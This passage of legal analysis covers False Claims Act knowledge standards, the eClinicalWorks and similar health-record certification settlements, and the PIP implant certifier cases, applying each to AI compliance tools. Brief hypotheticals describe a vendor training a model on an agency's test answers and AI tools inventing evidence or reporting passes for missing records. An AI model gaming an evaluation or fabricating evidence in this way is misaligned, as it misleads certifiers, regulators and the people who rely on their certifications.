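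The consultant's report made MORSECORP's knowledge in the later period much easier to prove. The company could have disagreed with the consultant, but after July 2022 it would almost certainly have been aware of a substantial risk that its score of 104 was wrong. Each invoice is a separate claim, so the company's state of mind when it sent each one matters. An honest mistake in 2021 could have protected the early invoices, but not those sent after the consultant's warning. According to Crowell & Moring, this was the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defence contractor's failure to re-evaluate and promptly update its score after an outside assessment.

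Other contractors have since settled over similar allegations. LOGZONE, which supplies logistics services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect score of 110, but Defense Department assessors found in 2024 that its score was negative. It paid $507,144 in June 2026 (National Law Review, *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement*, 2026). In November 2026 the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over security requirements in Army, NASA and missile-defence contracts. Smoak calls it the largest reported settlement in the Justice Department's recent series of cybersecurity cases (*ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, 2026).

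An AI tool could easily produce a score like MORSECORP's. It might read a company's written policies and mark a control as implemented whenever a policy describes it, even if nobody had switched the control on. The person who reported the score might sincerely believe it. If a better version of the tool returned -142 a year later and somebody at the company read the result, the company would be in much the same position as MORSECORP after the consultant's report.

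### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, one employee may know that a test rig was broken in May, and another may know that the company certified that it ran a test on the rig in May. Neither has any reason to suspect fraud. If their knowledge were combined, the company would know that the certification was false.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010) is the leading ruling against combining what different employees knew to prove a company's knowledge. The company had agreed to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission technical advice on recycling and releasing radioactive materials. The government alleged that it had sought payment while knowingly violating contract terms on conflicts of interest. The trial judge told jurors they could rely on the company's "collective knowledge", and they returned a verdict of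 $6.49 million. The appeals court threw out the judgment and ordered a new trial (Gibson Dunn, 2011).

*"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (Crowell & Moring, 2010) quotes a passage saying the instruction would have let the government prove scienter by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge held by various corporate officials". The court wanted to limit the Act to false or fraudulent claims and exclude accidental or even negligent breaches of contract. A claimant must therefore show that at least one person had a guilty state of mind about the claim.

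This rule made sense when combining the pieces of information took a lot of work. An AI system with access to the maintenance records and the certifications could find the broken test rig in seconds, but if nobody asked it to compare them, nobody at the company knew any more than before. A claimant might argue that a company with such a system has no excuse for not knowing. The claimant would have a better argument if somebody suspected a problem and chose not to ask, because that would be deliberate ignorance. The same argument applies to a manager who has the system send its warnings to an unread mailbox because she worries about what they might contain.

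### Relying on someone else's word

Signers also rely on statements from outside their companies. In *United States, ex rel. Omni Healthcare Inc. v. MD Spine Solutions LLC* (Thompson, 2025), the First Circuit decided a case about a laboratory, MD Labs, that relied on doctors' orders. MD Labs billed Medicare for tests that detect urinary infections from bacterial DNA. These tests are about a day faster than the traditional method, growing bacteria in a dish, but cost much more. Medicare pays only for tests that are "reasonable and necessary". Omni Healthcare, a medical practice in Florida, alleged that the DNA tests were unnecessary and that the laboratory knew it.

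Omni's main evidence was an email exchange from January 2018 between the laboratory's founders. One had drafted a letter telling Medicare's regional contractor that payment for the test was "quite robust" and suggesting they discuss how to avoid "future overpayments". The other wanted to wait at least six months, and to ask for guidance on medical necessity instead of a change in rates. They never contacted the contractor about rates or medical necessity.

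The court held that Omni did not have enough evidence of knowledge to reach a jury. The founders' suspicious-looking emails were mainly about how much Medicare paid, and neither man wrote that patients didn't need the test. The laboratory also produced evidence that it believed the DNA test was superior. SuperValu's emails were more damaging because its executives wrote about the very price the company was misreporting.

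The First Circuit also held that a laboratory can generally rely on a doctor's order to show that a test is reasonable and necessary, as Sidley's *First Circuit Clarifies Application of Medicare's "Reasonable and Necessary" Standard* (2025) reports. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *How Following "Doctors' Orders" Provided a Defense* explains that laboratories don't have to second-guess these orders unless they have information that the tests were unnecessary.

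Omni's owner, Craig Deligdish, wanted to strengthen his fraud case, so he told his assistants to order only the DNA test from MD Labs, even when a clinician had asked for the traditional one. Omni sent nearly 600 orders and samples between 2017 and 2019. Nothing suggested that MD Labs knew about the instruction, so it could treat the orders as ordinary medical orders.

If a clinic's AI tool chose the tests and issued the orders under doctors' names, a laboratory that didn't know this could probably rely on the orders too. A claimant would then have to look at what the clinic knew. The laboratory's position would be much weaker if it knew that the clinic's doctors approved hundreds of AI-drafted orders an hour.

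A company that relies on its own AI tool can't use this defence as easily. A doctor is a licensed professional responsible for deciding what the patient needs. The tool has no such responsibility, and the company chose it, configured it and can test it. The company can still argue that it honestly believed the output, but it would need to give its own reasons for that belief.

### Four signers

Suppose a defence contractor uses an AI tool to assess all 110 security controls and draft a certification with a score of 104. A manager signs the draft, but the true score is -142, as it was at MORSECORP. Whether she acted knowingly depends on what she did and noticed before she signed.

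If the signer never read the evidence, a statement that she had personally reviewed it would be false, and she would know that. If the document gives only the score, a claimant must show that she was aware of a substantial risk that the score was wrong. Signing without reading doesn't prove that by itself, because people often sign papers that a trusted colleague has prepared. The claimant's case would be stronger if the signer had found earlier mistakes in the tool's output, or had told someone that she would rather not look.

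Another argument comes from the law of fraud, on which the Court modelled its reading of the Act. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, treats a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker knows he lacks the basis he states or implies for it. Anyone who certifies a security score arguably implies that a person assessed the security. A manager who knows that nobody did, and has no idea whether the tool can assess security, may not have an honest belief in the score.

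A manager who checks a sample is in a better position, but how much better depends on the sample. The gap between 104 and -142 is 246 points. At a maximum of five points each, the tool must have wrongly passed at least 50 of the 110 controls. If the manager picks ten controls at random and checks them properly, the chance that she misses every error is:

(60/110) × (59/109) × … × (51/101) ≈ 0.0016

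That is about one in 600, so she would almost certainly discover that the score was badly wrong. If the tool had made only five errors, the same sample would miss all of them about 62% of the time. She could then sign a false certification while sincerely believing, with fairly good reason, that it was true.

If three of the ten controls she samples fail, the signer has good reason to expect about 30 failures among the other 100. Correcting the three and signing the rest would be strong evidence of reckless disregard, and worse for her than if she had checked nothing and suspected nothing. A manager who skips sampling to avoid this problem also risks liability, because deciding not to check for fear of what she might find is itself deliberate ignorance.

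The claimant's case is strongest against a manager who ignored a warning. If she read that the tool had found no evidence for 50 controls and signed anyway, she would be in nearly the same position as MORSECORP after July 2022. She could defend herself by showing that she investigated the warning and had a reason to think it was mistaken. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is much weaker evidence of what she knew, because it appears beside true and false answers alike. Warnings are also weaker evidence when the tool flags every control as uncertain, because a manager who sees 110 of them each month may sincerely stop regarding them as signs of trouble.

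The hardest case is a manager who knew the tool's error rate. Suppose tests have shown that the tool wrongly passes 3% of controls and that its errors are independent. Each of the certification's 110 lines then has a 97% chance of being right, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.97^110, or about 3.5%. So the manager knows that the document almost certainly contains at least one false statement, but not which statements are false.

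A claimant could say that the signer was conscious that the score was almost certainly false and signed anyway. She could answer that the Court required an *unjustifiable* risk, and that a 3% error rate may be lower than that of the human assessors whom the tool replaced. The average of about three errors would change the score by at most 16 or 17 points, which might not be material. That defence would not cover the score in this example, because 50 errors are far more than a 3% rate predicts. But sincere reliance on a competent test showing a 3% rate could still help her, because she would have had no reason to expect 50 errors.

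The signer would do better to disclose the tool's measured error rate along with its score. She would then be certifying a more modest claim, which she can honestly believe.

A company that never measures how often its AI tool invents evidence has no awkward figure in its files, but this gives it only partial protection, because deliberate ignorance is one of the three states of mind that count as knowledge. If engineers have complained that the tool invents evidence and managers cancel a test to avoid a written result, the cancellation is evidence of deliberate ignorance. If nobody suspected anything, it is much harder to show that the company knew.

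### Logs as evidence of knowledge

AI tools can record things that paper files don't, including the instructions a user typed, the drafts, the warnings, and when someone opened or approved each document. None of the courts in these cases had to decide what such records prove about a company's knowledge. The closest comparison is the SuperValu trial, where the jury was free to reject the executives' testimony about their beliefs because emails from the time were evidence against it.

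Logs could contradict a signer in the same way. If a manager testifies that she studied a 90-page safety file, but the log shows that she opened it for 40 seconds, a jury may not believe her. A typed instruction such as "remove the failed tests and make this pass" would damage her case more than most emails would. Liability under the Act also depends on what the defendant believed when it made the claim, and a log can show whether she opened a warning before or after she signed.

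The records may also help the signer. They may show that she asked the tool for its sources, compared several of them with the originals and corrected the errors she found. That would be evidence that she honestly believed what she signed, even if she missed an error elsewhere.

The company's liability is less certain when no person saw the warning. Suppose the tool writes in its log that it could not find a test report and assumed that the alarms passed. The company has that information but may not be aware of it. A claimant could argue that the company delegated the assessment to the tool and should answer for whatever the tool recorded, as it often would for an employee. But the Court tied scienter to what the defendant "thought and believed", in the words of the syllabus, the ruling's official summary. The D.C. Circuit would not combine facts that employees actually knew, so a court that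 followed it would probably be reluctant to treat an unread line in a log as the company's knowledge.

The unread log would still help a claimant who could connect it to a person, such as an administrator who had seen similar entries before or a manager who had turned off the alerts. The company's knowledge would then come from that person, and the log would show how serious a problem they had chosen to ignore.

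Once a lawyer or auditor reads the log, the company's legal position changes for every claim it submits afterwards. MORSECORP took eleven months to correct its score after one warning from a consultant. A company that runs an AI assessment every night might receive hundreds of warnings in that time, and would need somebody to read them and decide what to do.

### The sincere but careless signer

The Court's explanation of reckless disregard may not cover people who trust AI too much. The law firm WilmerHale (2023) pointed out that the ruling could be better for defendants than early reports suggested, emphasising the Court's statement that reckless defendants are "conscious of" the risk. A manager who has used a tool for a year, has never seen it fail and signs whatever it drafts may not be conscious of any substantial risk. She has been careless, but the Act does not punish negligence. As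 the tools become more fluent and reliable, her defence will become more believable, and the remaining errors may be ones that nobody expects.

Her company could still face contract claims and regulatory action that don't depend on what anyone knew. But neither normally brings triple damages, and only the False Claims Act would have given Kevin Berich a share of MORSECORP's payment.

The gap would be much smaller if courts accepted objective recklessness. A jury could decide that the risk of invented evidence was so obvious by 2026 that any manager should have known of it. That would protect the government better but bring the Act closer to punishing negligence, which the D.C. Circuit had tried to avoid. A small contractor that bought a well-reviewed tool and followed its instructions could face triple damages for an error its staff had no practical way to detect.

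Even under the stricter test, a careless signer can't win just by testifying that she had no doubts. Jurors may infer from the circumstances that she had them, as they did with SuperValu's executives. If the tool certified that a test took place on a day when the building was closed, jurors may not believe that she read the page and noticed nothing. The inference is weaker if the error was in one of 110 controls and that entry looked like the rest.

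An agency can narrow the gap without waiting for the courts by requiring the signer of a certification to list the controls she checked herself, the method she used and any warnings she left unresolved. A manager who had checked nothing would have to say so, and the agency could reject the certification. If she claimed checks she had not made, she would be making a false statement about her own work, and she would struggle to argue that the tool had led her to believe it.

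## When the software vendor pays: health-record systems built to pass their certification test

A signer who honestly believes her software's output may owe nothing under the False Claims Act, but the company that sold her the software may have known the output was false. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company that sells electronic health records to medical practices, agreed to pay $155 million to settle allegations of this kind. The government did not pursue its customers, who had signed the statements and received the federal money.

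In 2009 Congress set up a programme that paid doctors to move from paper to electronic records. Medicare offered each doctor up to $43,720 over five years, and Medicaid up to $63,750 over six. A doctor had to attest every year that she used certified software and had met targets for using it. To get its product certified, a vendor attested to a private certification body that the product met the government's criteria, and an accredited laboratory tested it.

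### Sixteen drug codes

One criterion for electronic prescriptions required the software to identify drugs by their codes in RxNorm, a standard vocabulary that covers each drug, formulation and dosage, so that pharmacies and other record systems could read the order accurately. The test scripts were public and named the sixteen drugs the vendor would have to prescribe. According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, eClinicalWorks typed the codes for those sixteen drugs into its test software instead of connecting it to the full database. The company attested in April 2013 that it met the criteria, and the certification body certified the software that July.

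The body tested the software again in May 2015, using the same sixteen drugs. The software passed again, although it still didn't send RxNorm codes when doctors used it. Testing a prescription for any other drug would have exposed the problem.

The government also alleged that the software's logs did not accurately record what users had done, and that its checks for dangerous drug combinations could fail when a doctor customised a prescription. It said the software also miscalculated how often doctors gave patients a summary of a visit, a figure they had to report, by counting each patient once instead of counting every visit. After an auditor noticed this in 2012, an employee wrote in an internal email, "I'm not sure how to justify our numbers on this one."

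In a letter to customers, eClinicalWorks (2017) denied any wrongdoing and called the missing codes "completely inadvertent". It pointed out that the codes were free, that most major pharmacies did not support them, and that its users had successfully sent more than 500 million prescriptions with a different set of codes. Those facts bear on how much harm the omission did, but they don't explain why anyone would type in exactly the sixteen codes on the test, if that is what happened. The company had a better answer to another allegation, that users could not export all their patients' records at once. Its first certification body had accepted the export function in 2013, and a second rejected it in 2015.

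### Who paid, and why the doctors didn't

The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* itemizes the settlement. The company and three of its founders, chief executive Girish Navani, chief medical officer Rajesh Dharampuriya and chief operating officer Mahesh Navani, were jointly and severally liable for $154.92 million, so the government could have collected the whole sum from any one of them. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. According to the complaint, the developer was in charge of the drug-code function and one of the managers submitted the certification application. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City and brought the original suit, received about $30 million. No court ruled on the allegations.

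By November 2016, 39,480 healthcare providers had used the software and attested that they qualified for payments. The settlement works out to about $3,900 per provider. The complaint alleges that the providers submitted false attestations "unknowingly", and they were not liable under the Act without knowledge.

The government might still have asked doctors for its money back, since recovering a mistaken payment doesn't always require fault. Part B News' *CMS tips eClinicalWorks users that they won't be coming* reports that the Medicare agency told a trade publication it would not. The agency accepted that doctors rely on their software for accurate reporting, and it expected about $125 million of the settlement to go back to the incentive programme. It later clarified that it meant doctors who had attested in good faith, so a doctor who had known about the missing codes could not count on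 the same treatment.

### How a vendor causes a claim it never submits

The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly presents a false claim "or causes to be presented" one. It also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to make a false statement that is material to a claim. The government's case against eClinicalWorks had four steps:

1. The company told the certification body that its software met criteria that it did not meet.
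2. The certification body relied on that statement and on the test results, and certified the software.
3. Doctors who used the software attested to the government that they used certified technology.
4. The government paid them, because using certified technology was a condition of payment.

The doctors made the claims, but the government alleged that employees of the vendor, eClinicalWorks, knew the software didn't send the codes. The Act allows for one party to make the claims and another to have the knowledge. Because the employees allegedly knew about the problem themselves, this also isn't the kind of "collective knowledge" that the D.C. Circuit rejected.

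The third step is complicated because the software did have a certificate, so a doctor who wrote that she used certified software was literally telling the truth. The government answered that a certificate obtained by deception did not count.

In 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia accepted similar reasoning in a second whistleblower suit against the same company, *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*. The suit concerns a later version of the software, certified in December 2017, about seven months after the settlement. Three computer specialists who supported medical practices alleged that an intruder could read and change patient records without a password. The government declined to join their suit. eClinicalWorks asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, but he refused on the certification claim.

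The judge relied on a line of cases that began with a 1943 Supreme Court ruling. Under those cases, a company that obtains a government benefit through a material misrepresentation can be liable for later claims that depend on that benefit. Here the benefit was the certificate. A jury could find that the company would not have received it without making false statements, and that the government paid ineligible doctors as a result.

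eClinicalWorks argued that whether its software met the criteria was a matter of reasonable opinion. An appeals court had protected doctors on that ground when they made sincere clinical judgements about whether patients were terminally ill. The judge thought the software criteria were precise enough for a qualified person to check. He also rejected the company's attempt to blame users and intruders, since the criteria required software that could withstand some misuse.

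Passing the tests did not help the company either, because in the judge's view vendors promise that their technology meets the criteria "whether or not it is tested". An outside assessor appointed under the 2017 settlement had reported that the company's certification team seemed to exist to pass the test "and little else".

The company's best argument under *Escobar* was that officials kept paying and left the certificate in place after learning of the alleged flaws. The judge gave this less weight because the payments went to innocent doctors. The Justice Department had told him that Medicare was arguably obliged to keep paying while the software was certified. Officials had also pressed the company to fix the flaws. The ruling only allowed a jury to hear the claim. One estimate put the incentives at stake at up to $388 million, or more than $1.1 billion when tripled.

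The ruling also describes eClinicalWorks's dispute with its outside assessor, Quandary Peak. In 2020 the firm warned the health department's inspector general that the software was unsafe. eClinicalWorks accused some of the firm's team of ethnic bias and asked the inspector general to remove it. Quandary Peak denied the accusation, and the inspector general refused the request. eClinicalWorks then pursued its claims against the firm directly and obtained a confidential agreement that replaced key members of the team, including its leader. The new leader testified that he had no training in software security. According to the whistleblowers, the later reports were far less critical.

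### Practice Fusion and NextGen

The federal prosecutors in Vermont who handled the first eClinicalWorks case later settled with other record vendors, including Practice Fusion (Justice Department, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*) and NextGen (Justice Department, *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*).

| Vendor | Settlement | How it allegedly obtained certification | Improper payments |
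|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | $155 million (2017) | Typed in the sixteen drug codes on the test | Alleged credits and gifts to customers who recommended the software |
| Practice Fusion | $145 million (2020) | Claimed a data-export feature that several versions lacked | Admitted seeking nearly $1 million from an opioid company for an on-screen alert |
| NextGen | $31 million (2023) | Relied on an extra product designed only to run the test scripts | Alleged credits, often worth as much as $10,000, for recommendations that led to sales |

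In all three cases the government alleged that the vendor had deceived its certification body and so caused doctors to make false claims. The NextGen allegations most resemble the sixteen codes. NextGen's extra product allegedly hid that the software doctors received could not do some basic things, such as record vital signs properly. Commins (2023) reports in *NextGen Will Pay $31M to Settle False Claims Allegations* that NextGen denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid costly litigation.

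The totals also cover the kickback claims, so they do not show what the certification claims alone were worth. More than $26 million of Practice Fusion's total was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the opioid scheme. The company had let the opioid maker's marketing department help design an alert for doctors, and had told the maker that the alert would lead to more prescriptions. The alert appeared while doctors were treating patients, though a doctor still made each decision to prescribe.

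### AI that suggests diagnoses

An AI tool that suggests diagnoses can affect federal payments much more directly than a missing drug code. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private health plans a fixed monthly amount for each patient, and pays more for patients with more serious diagnoses. A diagnosis from an outpatient visit must have required or affected the patient's care at that visit. A tool could therefore produce a false claim by suggesting a disease that the patient really has but that nobody dealt with at the appointment.

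Enforcers first challenged such suggestions when they came from people and simpler software. The Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* reports that affiliates of the health group Kaiser Permanente agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million. The government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then sent doctors "queries" urging them to add these to the records, sometimes more than a year after the visit. It also alleged that Kaiser tied bonuses to the results and ignored warnings from its own doctors. The allegations covered 2009 to 2018 and did not mention AI.

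In February 2026 the health department's inspector general published guidance for Medicare Advantage that mentions AI. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) quotes a passage that lists queries to doctors, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms", as potentially abusive and fraudulent. The inspector general is concerned about prompts to add diagnoses that patients did not have or that did not affect their care, according to Parker Poe's *OIG Guidance Warns Physician Practices of Compliance Risks* (2026). The guidance does not prohibit AI, and Frier Levitt, another law firm, notes that it is voluntary and creates no new legal duties.

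Courts have supported these arguments less than O'Melveny's account might suggest. The firm writes that enforcers have already argued that AI prompts usurp doctors' judgement, but the 2020 ruling it cites, in a case against the hospital group Sutter Health, describes data mining and reminders from coders. Kaiser settled. The Georgia judge accepted that a vendor can cause a doctor's false report, but the vendor in that case had allegedly lied to get a certificate, which is different from suggesting a doubtful diagnosis.

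### AI vendors' defences

The argument that worked in Georgia could apply to AI that drafts compliance documents. Suppose a vendor sells federal contractors a tool that writes fire-alarm certifications, and the vendor's engineers discover that it reports a pass whenever a test record is missing. The vendor does not fix the fault and tells customers that every result comes from a real record. A contractor's manager believes this and signs a false certification, and the contractor invoices the government. The vendor has knowingly caused a false claim, even though it never dealt with the government. If the engineers had not discovered the fault and had no reason to suspect it, neither the vendor nor the manager would have acted knowingly, and nobody would be liable under the Act.

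A vendor could also rig a test of its AI. If an agency evaluates the tool on 200 known records and the vendor trains the model on the correct answers, the vendor has done roughly what eClinicalWorks allegedly did with sixteen codes. This would be harder to find than typed-in codes because the model would not contain the answers as readable text, so investigators would need the training data or the engineers' messages. Test questions can also get into training data by accident, and a vendor that didn't know this had happened would have a much better defence, at least until it found out.

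A company that sells a general-purpose AI tool is a less likely target. O'Melveny warns that AI vendors may be liable if they sell to government contractors and know that government requirements apply to the product. The maker of a general chatbot may not even know that a clinic is using it to write bills. A company that sells the same model as a Medicare coding assistant and advertises higher payments is harder to defend. When one company makes the model and another turns it into a billing product, the second will usually know more about the resulting claims.

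Vendors will also argue that a person made the final decision, as Fina and Suzor expect. The strength of this argument depends on what that person could check. Doctors could not have found the sixteen codes by reading their own attestations, so their signatures gave eClinicalWorks little protection. If a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis next to the lab result behind it, she can judge it for herself, and the vendor can reasonably say that accepting a bad suggestion was her mistake. The vendor's position is weaker if she can accept a suggestion with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, and weaker still if the vendor earns a fee for every diagnosis she adds. Practice Fusion paid even though doctors wrote the prescriptions, but that case doesn't settle whether vendors are liable for honest suggestions, because the law treats a claim that results from a kickback as false in itself.

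Few vendors will know about a particular patient's bill, which is a good defence to an isolated error, such as one wrong diagnosis among thousands that the vendor had no reason to suspect, but a poor defence to a known defect that affects every customer. Under the government's theory, eClinicalWorks had to know only that its software fell short of the certification requirements and that customers would rely on the certificate to get paid, not which doctor was claiming what. An AI vendor that monitors its tool centrally may see a pattern of unsupported diagnoses long before any one clinic could.

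Good testing and prompt repairs can help show that a vendor was honest. The Georgia judge discussed an earlier case in which Kaplan University succeeded partly because it had a robust compliance system and independent legal advice. eClinicalWorks made the same argument, but before its 2017 settlement it had no compliance officer and no written policies on certification.

### What a contract can shift

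Many vendors of AI billing tools make the customer solely responsible for following the rules, and some require the customer to cover the vendor's costs if billing errors lead to claims against the vendor. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that vendors almost never promise the same in return. These contracts can affect which company bears a loss, but the government isn't a party to them and can still pursue either company. The firm expects the government to use such terms against clinics, as written proof that they knew the tool had limits and accepted responsibility for its output.

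A disclaimer protects the vendor best when it is specific. If a vendor tells a clinic that its tool suggests an unsupported diagnosis in about one chart in 25, the clinic knows what to check for, and the vendor has not misled it. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not excuse a vendor that knew its tool invented results whenever a record was missing, and it would not correct a false statement to a certification body.

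A vendor's promise to report known defects may be worth more to a clinic than a promise to share the cost of a lawsuit, because the clinic can then stop sending false claims. The 2017 settlement required eClinicalWorks to report defects to its customers. The company had to tell them promptly about safety problems, keep a full list of those problems on its customer portal, provide updated software for free, and transfer their data to a competitor without penalty if they wanted to leave.

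## When the outside certifier did not look: the PIP breast implants

In the eClinicalWorks case, the government treated the body that certified the software as a victim of the vendor's deception. European courts have had to decide whether a deceived certifier can also be liable. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with silicone not approved for that use. It went into liquidation in March 2010, and thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified its quality system.

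### How PIP kept its certificates

To sell breast implants in the EU, a manufacturer had to hire a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a member state has appointed to check products against EU rules. The manufacturer needed the notified body's certificates before it could sign its own attestation, called a declaration of conformity, and put the CE mark on its implants.

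TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to the chronology in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. In March 2004, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants, which specified a gel made by the American company NuSil. By then PIP had been using a different gel for about seventeen months.

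PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, and employees hid the gel when they heard auditors were coming. The French health products agency discovered the substitution after a two-day inspection in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the health ministry recommended that women have them removed as a precaution. In 2016, an appeal court convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

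Olivier Aumaître, a lawyer for the victims, put their number at 400,000 worldwide. He told the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin that compensation of €15,000 each would total €6 billion. Far fewer have won anything in court. In one set of cases, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the judges admitted claims from 13,456 women but rejected those of 6,205 others, whose papers did not show that they had the certified model.

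### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the medical-device rules required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations, which included deciding whether the certificate could stand.

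The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who receive the devices, but that national law decides whether those people can sue. National courts must treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and must not make them practically impossible to pursue. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, describe the Court as batting the question of direct liability "firmly back to the national courts".

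### Why France and Germany diverged

In Germany, Schmitt had to show that TÜV Rheinland had broken either a contractual duty or a legal rule meant to protect her, although she had no contract with it. French law, by contrast, makes anyone who causes damage through fault liable for it, and it lets someone outside a contract sue over a breach that harmed them.

The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that every German court that heard a PIP case before the Schmitt ruling found TÜV Rheinland not liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's own claim in June 2017. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same court accepted that the medical-device rules could protect patients in the sense German law requires, so a claim was possible in principle, but none succeeded. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* reports that the last German claim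 has finally failed and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims.

French courts disagreed with one another for a decade:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned, retrial in Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | In TÜV Rheinland's favour |
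| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in other cases | Liable from April 2001 |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Breach of duty upheld, dates and damages sent to Lyon |

The 2015 ruling would have made about 1,700 women repay compensation (Medical Xpress, *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants*, 2018). The Aix court's 2021 ruling awarded each woman €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021), or about €40 million for all 13,456. In a later case, the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

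The French litigation is unfinished. The 2023 rulings settled that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty in the cases from Aix and Paris, but left the Lyon appeal court to decide which women the company must compensate and how much. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that Lyon's judgments could go back to the Cour de cassation.

TÜV Rheinland's defence is that PIP deceived it too, and that its job was to check the manufacturer's procedures, not to test implants. The French criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud. The civil courts considered whether a careful certifier would have detected the deception, and held it liable.

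### Twenty thousand implants and no gel

PIP's deception was incomplete because it hid its purchases of the wrong gel but did not invent purchases of the right one. Its records therefore showed that purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the silicone implants, as many as in the previous three years together.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited in November 2004 and checked the purchasing department. They later told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit. The Cour de cassation agreed with the Aix court that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. The Aix court thought such a visit would inevitably have exposed the fraud, since employees hid the gel only when they expected auditors. It added that asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered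 would have been enough.

TÜV Rheinland replied that the check was much harder than it sounded, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from everything PIP bought, work out how many implants used it, and allow for stock and cancelled orders. PIP also bought seven other silicone gels from NuSil. The objection is fair in general but weak for 2004. To make that year's implants from stock, PIP would have needed to store about as much gel as it had used in the previous three years, while its purchases were falling.

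A second ruling from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), lists further warning signs. The auditors had repeatedly found serious departures from the approved quality system, in sterilisation and in the handling of complaints and incidents. They had also been unable to check a complaints database. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had corrected each problem and that audits work by sampling. Neither argument excused it from noticing that the problems kept accumulating.

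The courts also held TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company that supplied auditors, liable as a subcontractor. The company argued that only the notified body could decide whether to keep a certificate in force. But its auditors had signed final reports that played down the problems and recommended keeping the certification. The company had also grown too close to PIP and handled fee-setting for the notified body.

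Both appeal courts had contradicted themselves about dates. The Aix court held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants from April 2001, although it had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Paris court started liability in September 2006, although it had found that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004. If the Lyon court starts liability in November 2004, a woman who received her implants in 2003 may have no claim against the certifier, even if they contained the same gel as later implants.

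### What counts as a sign when AI reads the file

A notified body could now give an AI tool the whole technical file, including the purchase orders and complaints. If the tool writes "no approved gel purchased in 2004" in a report that no auditor opens, the unread warning may not count as the company's knowledge under the False Claims Act. In France it would very probably count as a sign of non-compliance, because the courts looked at what was in the records the auditors had checked, not at whether any particular auditor had noticed the problem. The warning would also help the claimant by proving that the certifier's own method could detect the anomaly.

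TÜV Rheinland told the Cour de cassation that only facts known to a notified body can be signs. The court did not rule on this, because that part of the appeal attacked reasons that the lower court had not needed for its decision. A certifier could therefore still argue that it did not know about a line in a report it never opened. This seems unlikely to work if the certifier had chosen to have the tool read the file in place of an auditor. In Germany, a flag might help a claimant more than in France, since it would supply the evidence of non-compliance that Schmitt had not been able to establish.

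If the tool reads the same purchase orders and reports nothing, the certifier's position is not much better. An auditor who overlooked the missing gel was careless, and a certifier that relied on software would have to explain why it trusted a tool that missed the same thing. It could point to careful tests showing that the tool normally catches such gaps. If it had never tested the tool on a file with a known fraud, it could say little to justify that trust.

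It is harder to judge a pattern that no human auditor would have found, such as a slight link between complaint dates and deliveries across thousands of pages. The French rulings concern a mismatch that the courts called obvious, but what is obvious depends partly on the tools available. The reconciliation that TÜV Rheinland described as complex is the kind of task an AI tool can do quickly, so courts may come to expect it of every certifier. That would be fairer than setting a higher standard only for certifiers who bought good tools, which would give certifiers a reason to keep using paper samples.

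A tool that raises 400 flags on every file creates the opposite problem, because nobody can make 400 surprise visits. The EU ruling refers to evidence that a device may not comply, and most flags won't amount to that. A missing signature on one training record, for example, is less serious than a year without any approved gel. Flags that reappear audit after audit resemble the recurring problems at PIP and are more dangerous to ignore. A certifier would be wise to record who looked at each serious flag and why they closed it.

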